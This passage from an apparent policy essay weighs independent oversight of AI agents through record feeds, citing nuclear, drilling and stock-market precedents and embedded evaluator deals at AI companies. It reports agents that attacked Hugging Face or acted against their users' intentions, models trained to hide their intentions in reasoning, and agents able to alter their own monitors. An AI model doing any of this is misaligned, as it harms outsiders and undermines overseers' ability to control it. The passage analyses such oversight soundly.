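The link gives the commission enough information to check the company's judgement and advise on protecting people nearby, but the company still runs the plant. Experts can read the feed quickly because it contains a limited number of quantities with known normal ranges.

The system's weakness is that it relies on the plant's own staff to declare an emergency. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the accident began at about four in the morning, and the plant declared a site emergency almost three hours later. A link that waited for the declaration would have sent no data during that time, and the rules would have allowed another hour's delay. An agent's deployer could also fail to recognize an emergency promptly, so software, rather than the deployer's staff, should activate the agent's feed.

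Besides using the link, the commission permanently stations inspectors at each operating plant, with access to the site and its staff. They learn what normal operation looks like, which makes the data easier to interpret in an emergency.

For the riskier kinds of offshore well in the US, the drilling company receives live data and the safety regulator gets access on request. The Deepwater Horizon rig was already sending live data from its well to shore before the blowout in April 2010 that killed 11 people. The data survived the loss of the rig, and investigators used it to reconstruct the accident, but sending it ashore did not prevent the blowout. A 2016 rule made live monitoring compulsory for these wells. The company must collect the data continuously, send it ashore and have qualified people able to watch it there. A 2019 revision gave companies more freedom in how to organise the monitoring.

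The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered requiring a live feed of stock market records and decided against it. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central record of orders and trades in US shares and options. In May 2010, the SEC proposed that brokers and exchanges report to it in real time, at an estimated cost of about $4 billion to set up and $2.1 billion a year to run. The final rule of 2012 gave them until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The SEC accepted that investigators could do most of their work with data a day old.

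Automatic safeguards protect the market while the regulator waits for records. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. A futures exchange's automatic five-second pause halted the fall in the contract at the centre of the crash, while officials took almost five months to publish an explanation. The regulator later received better records. For agents, this favours having whoever runs the tool, such as the payments platform, apply fast automatic limits, and sending an independent overseer a complete file the next morning.

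None of these three regulators reads everything live. The nuclear regulator comes closest, but only after someone has declared an emergency. The precedents therefore offer decent support for feeds triggered by an event, but little for continuous ones. The case for speed is stronger for agents in one respect, because an overseer might be able to stop an agent with a single signed command, whereas nobody can safely shut in a well from an office.

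### How much an outsider can read

Receiving a large volume of data is no longer difficult. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes in one billion rows a day, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The manufacturer's payment agent makes 28,800 tool calls a day, so a billion rows is roughly what 35,000 such agents would produce.

The FCA plans to have an AI agent, its "market first responder", read some of the records. The agent is supposed to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, which would free human supervisors for harder cases. The Mills Review, a 2026 study of how AI might change retail financial services, recommended that the FCA use AI agents to supervise firms. It also said the FCA would need to adjust its thresholds so that closer monitoring did not discourage reasonable risk-taking.

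A row of trading data is far easier to interpret than an agent's trace because it has a fixed set of fields, and a price means the same thing in every row. Reading the full traces of 35,000 payment agents would cost an overseer about $2.5 million a day in computing alone, at the earlier price of $1 per million tokens.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard agents' text is to interpret, even for experts with time to read it. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had unusually generous computing limits and staff who answered their questions, but there was still too much material for people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother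 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes investigator Ryan Greenblatt as saying that these agents' findings were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

This is a serious objection to the idea that an outsider could use a full live stream. METR itself thinks a thorough investigation of an agent's motives could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But an overseer can pause an agent without explaining its motives, for example when a record shows that a supposedly offline agent has connected to the internet. An outsider can therefore act on a short list of clear signs within minutes, but probably can't yet make good use of the rest of the records that quickly.

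The overseer also needs someone on duty at all hours. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes about five people working 35 hours each. It needs authority as well. The nuclear regulator and the FCA have legal powers over the companies they watch, whereas a nonprofit evaluator can only do what its contract allows.

### The deployers' case

Companies have good reasons to resist a feed, the most concrete being to protect trade secrets. When an AI company uses agents for research, their records contain its training methods and unreleased results. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though none of METR's main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what was speeding up Anthropic's AI R&D would be commercially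 sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In his full statement, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

McCandlish's argument is about publication, so an overseer could still read the evidence in confidence, as METR did. But anyone who reads it could leak it. According to Reuters, AI companies worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival, and the measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from serving two companies at once. Attackers can also target an overseer. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

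Companies also have a real, if more self-interested, concern about liability. A feed creates a time-stamped copy of everything the company could have known, which a plaintiff can compare with what the company did. In the manufacturer's case, a supplier's lawyer could show that the warning arrived three hours before the payment became final. Protecting the copy from use in lawsuits, as with cockpit recordings, would help. The protection shouldn't extend to the manufacturer's own originals, or companies could use the feed to shield evidence that courts can already obtain.

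Outsiders also lack context, which comes largely from people. A strange payment may be proper because the finance officer agreed to it in a meeting, and an overseer who pauses the agent will delay an honest supplier's money. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says of outside assessors that employees "help you find your blind spots". She is criticizing limits on access, but her point applies equally to an overseer with only the logs, who will raise more false alarms and miss problems that any employee could have mentioned.

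A feed could also make the records less reliable. Staff who expect an outsider to read their comments may discuss matters by phone instead. A developer that worries about an outsider reading its agents' chain of thought also has a reason to train its models to write harmless-looking reasoning, which can teach them to hide their intentions. This may be the most important objection, because such training would make the record less useful to everyone, including the developer. An overseer could reduce the risk by prohibiting developers from training models against its alerts and by basing its triggers on actions wherever possible.

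Near-real-time oversight can blur who is responsible. Drilling companies raised this while the 2016 rule was in draft, arguing that people ashore might end up making the crew's decisions. A manufacturer that knows an overseer is watching may watch less closely itself and later treat the overseer's silence as approval. The nuclear arrangement offers a workable answer, because the company stays responsible for its plant whatever the regulator sees. A contract or law could state the same for agents, though it would not stop a finance officer from assuming that somebody else has checked.

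Together, these objections make a strong case against sending the overseer a full stream from every deployer. They are much weaker against a feed of a few coded fields, which reveals few secrets and no private discussions and which fewer people need to see. Whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks therefore depends on what the overseer receives, and for the payment agent they probably do if the feed is narrow.

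### What AI companies allow in late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators. The resulting arrangements come closest to independent oversight of agents inside an AI company.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

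Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of their reports, but they may object publicly. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in this tier so far.

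OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and announced them on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor and company | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as the company's own risk teams can | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; narrowly defined redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, sampled transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
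| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, over four months | Approved staff contacts; can report staff conversations only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo establishes the facts independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests and past transcripts, over six weeks | No published results on internal-only models; OpenAI approves the assessors' staff |
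| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these arrangements, as the companies and assessors describe them, includes a live feed of agents' records. METR's access at Anthropic could come close, since METR's staff can presumably open the latest monitoring results if Anthropic's risk teams can. But customer data is off limits, so METR would probably not see the traces of a customer's payment agent. The access is mainly useful for watching the agents Anthropic runs itself.

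METR's earlier work was slower still. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the four weeks ending on 16 March, and METR published it in May. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. A report of this kind can reveal a pattern across companies, but it can't interrupt an incident.

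Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI fired and formerly the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

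Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the pilots as a first step, and that seems right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine.

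Control over publication has caused the sharpest disputes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text of reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

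It is reasonable to give a developer time to fix a flaw before a public report, but the same delay would defeat the purpose of an urgent warning. If an embedded evaluator had noticed OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have needed to hear within hours. Transluce's agreement lets it take disagreements over its access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms it has published include no procedure for warning an affected outsider.

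These evaluators are only partly independent. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work and reach their own conclusions, but the companies choose which evaluators get access and could presumably decline to renew it. METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their Hugging Face report, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

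Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank can't choose its examiners, and it has far more of them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the material. That is likely if they try to read everything, which is another reason to send them a selection of urgent records automatically.

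### Four designs compared

There are options between a live stream of records and no records at all. The table compares four designs for the manufacturer's payment agent, which makes 1,440 payments a day. The assumed rate of trigger misfires is one in 1,000 payments.

| Design | Speed | Independence | Exposure | Cost to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | The outsider learns of trouble when the deployer reports it or a victim complains | None | No records leave the company | None |
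| Live digests, content on demand | Digests arrive within a minute; content takes hours or days after a request | The deployer can't rewrite the record unnoticed, but the overseer has to know when to ask | 46 kilobytes of digests a day, plus whatever the overseer requests | Almost nothing until there is a request |
| Triggered release | Minutes after the trigger | Good, if the overseer sets and tests the triggers itself | About ten harmless traces a week, plus those of real problems | Less than two hours of human review a week |
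| Full stream | Seconds | Highest, since the overseer can look for anything | Every trace, about 288 megabytes a day | $72 a day for a monitor to read it, plus staff around the clock |

For a low-stakes agent, such as one that summarises newsletters, the deployer can keep the records itself. An error does little harm and someone can usually correct it, so even the small expense of an overseer would be hard to justify. If the agent's summaries feed another agent that can spend money, live digests are an inexpensive precaution that preserves the evidence with almost no loss of privacy.

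The payment agent justifies more oversight. Live digests would protect its whole record, and triggers such as a changed bank account or a missing report would immediately release a few coded fields to the overseer. These triggers would miss a fraudster who had also altered the ledger. To catch such fraud, the overseer could run its own monitor over the full traces every night, preferably in a protected environment at the manufacturer.

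Reading the full traces every night costs $26,280 a year and, under the earlier assumptions, saves $41,760. If the five staff of a round-the-clock desk cost $750,000 a year and served 100 similar agents, each deployer would pay an extra $7,500 a year, but the added speed would save only $1,380. The manufacturer would do better to pay for the nightly reading and let software hold suspicious payments. This result depends on how often the finance desk misses fraud. If it missed only one fraud in 50, the nightly reading would save about $8,400, less than it costs.

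A full stream is easier to justify for agents that could severely harm outsiders within hours or days and whose bad actions nobody can list in advance. The clearest examples are agents with advanced hacking skills that an AI company is training or testing with some safeguards removed, and agents that can change the company's own monitors. The company's rivals would want these records, so copying them to an outside server would be dangerous. Embedded evaluators could avoid this risk by reading the stream on a screen inside the building. Keyholders could store sealed copies elsewhere that none of them could open alone.

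Those evaluators would need software to sort the incoming records, enough staff to cover nights, and the power to pause a test until a senior person at the company answered them. They would also need permission to warn an affected organisation directly, without waiting for the company to approve the wording.
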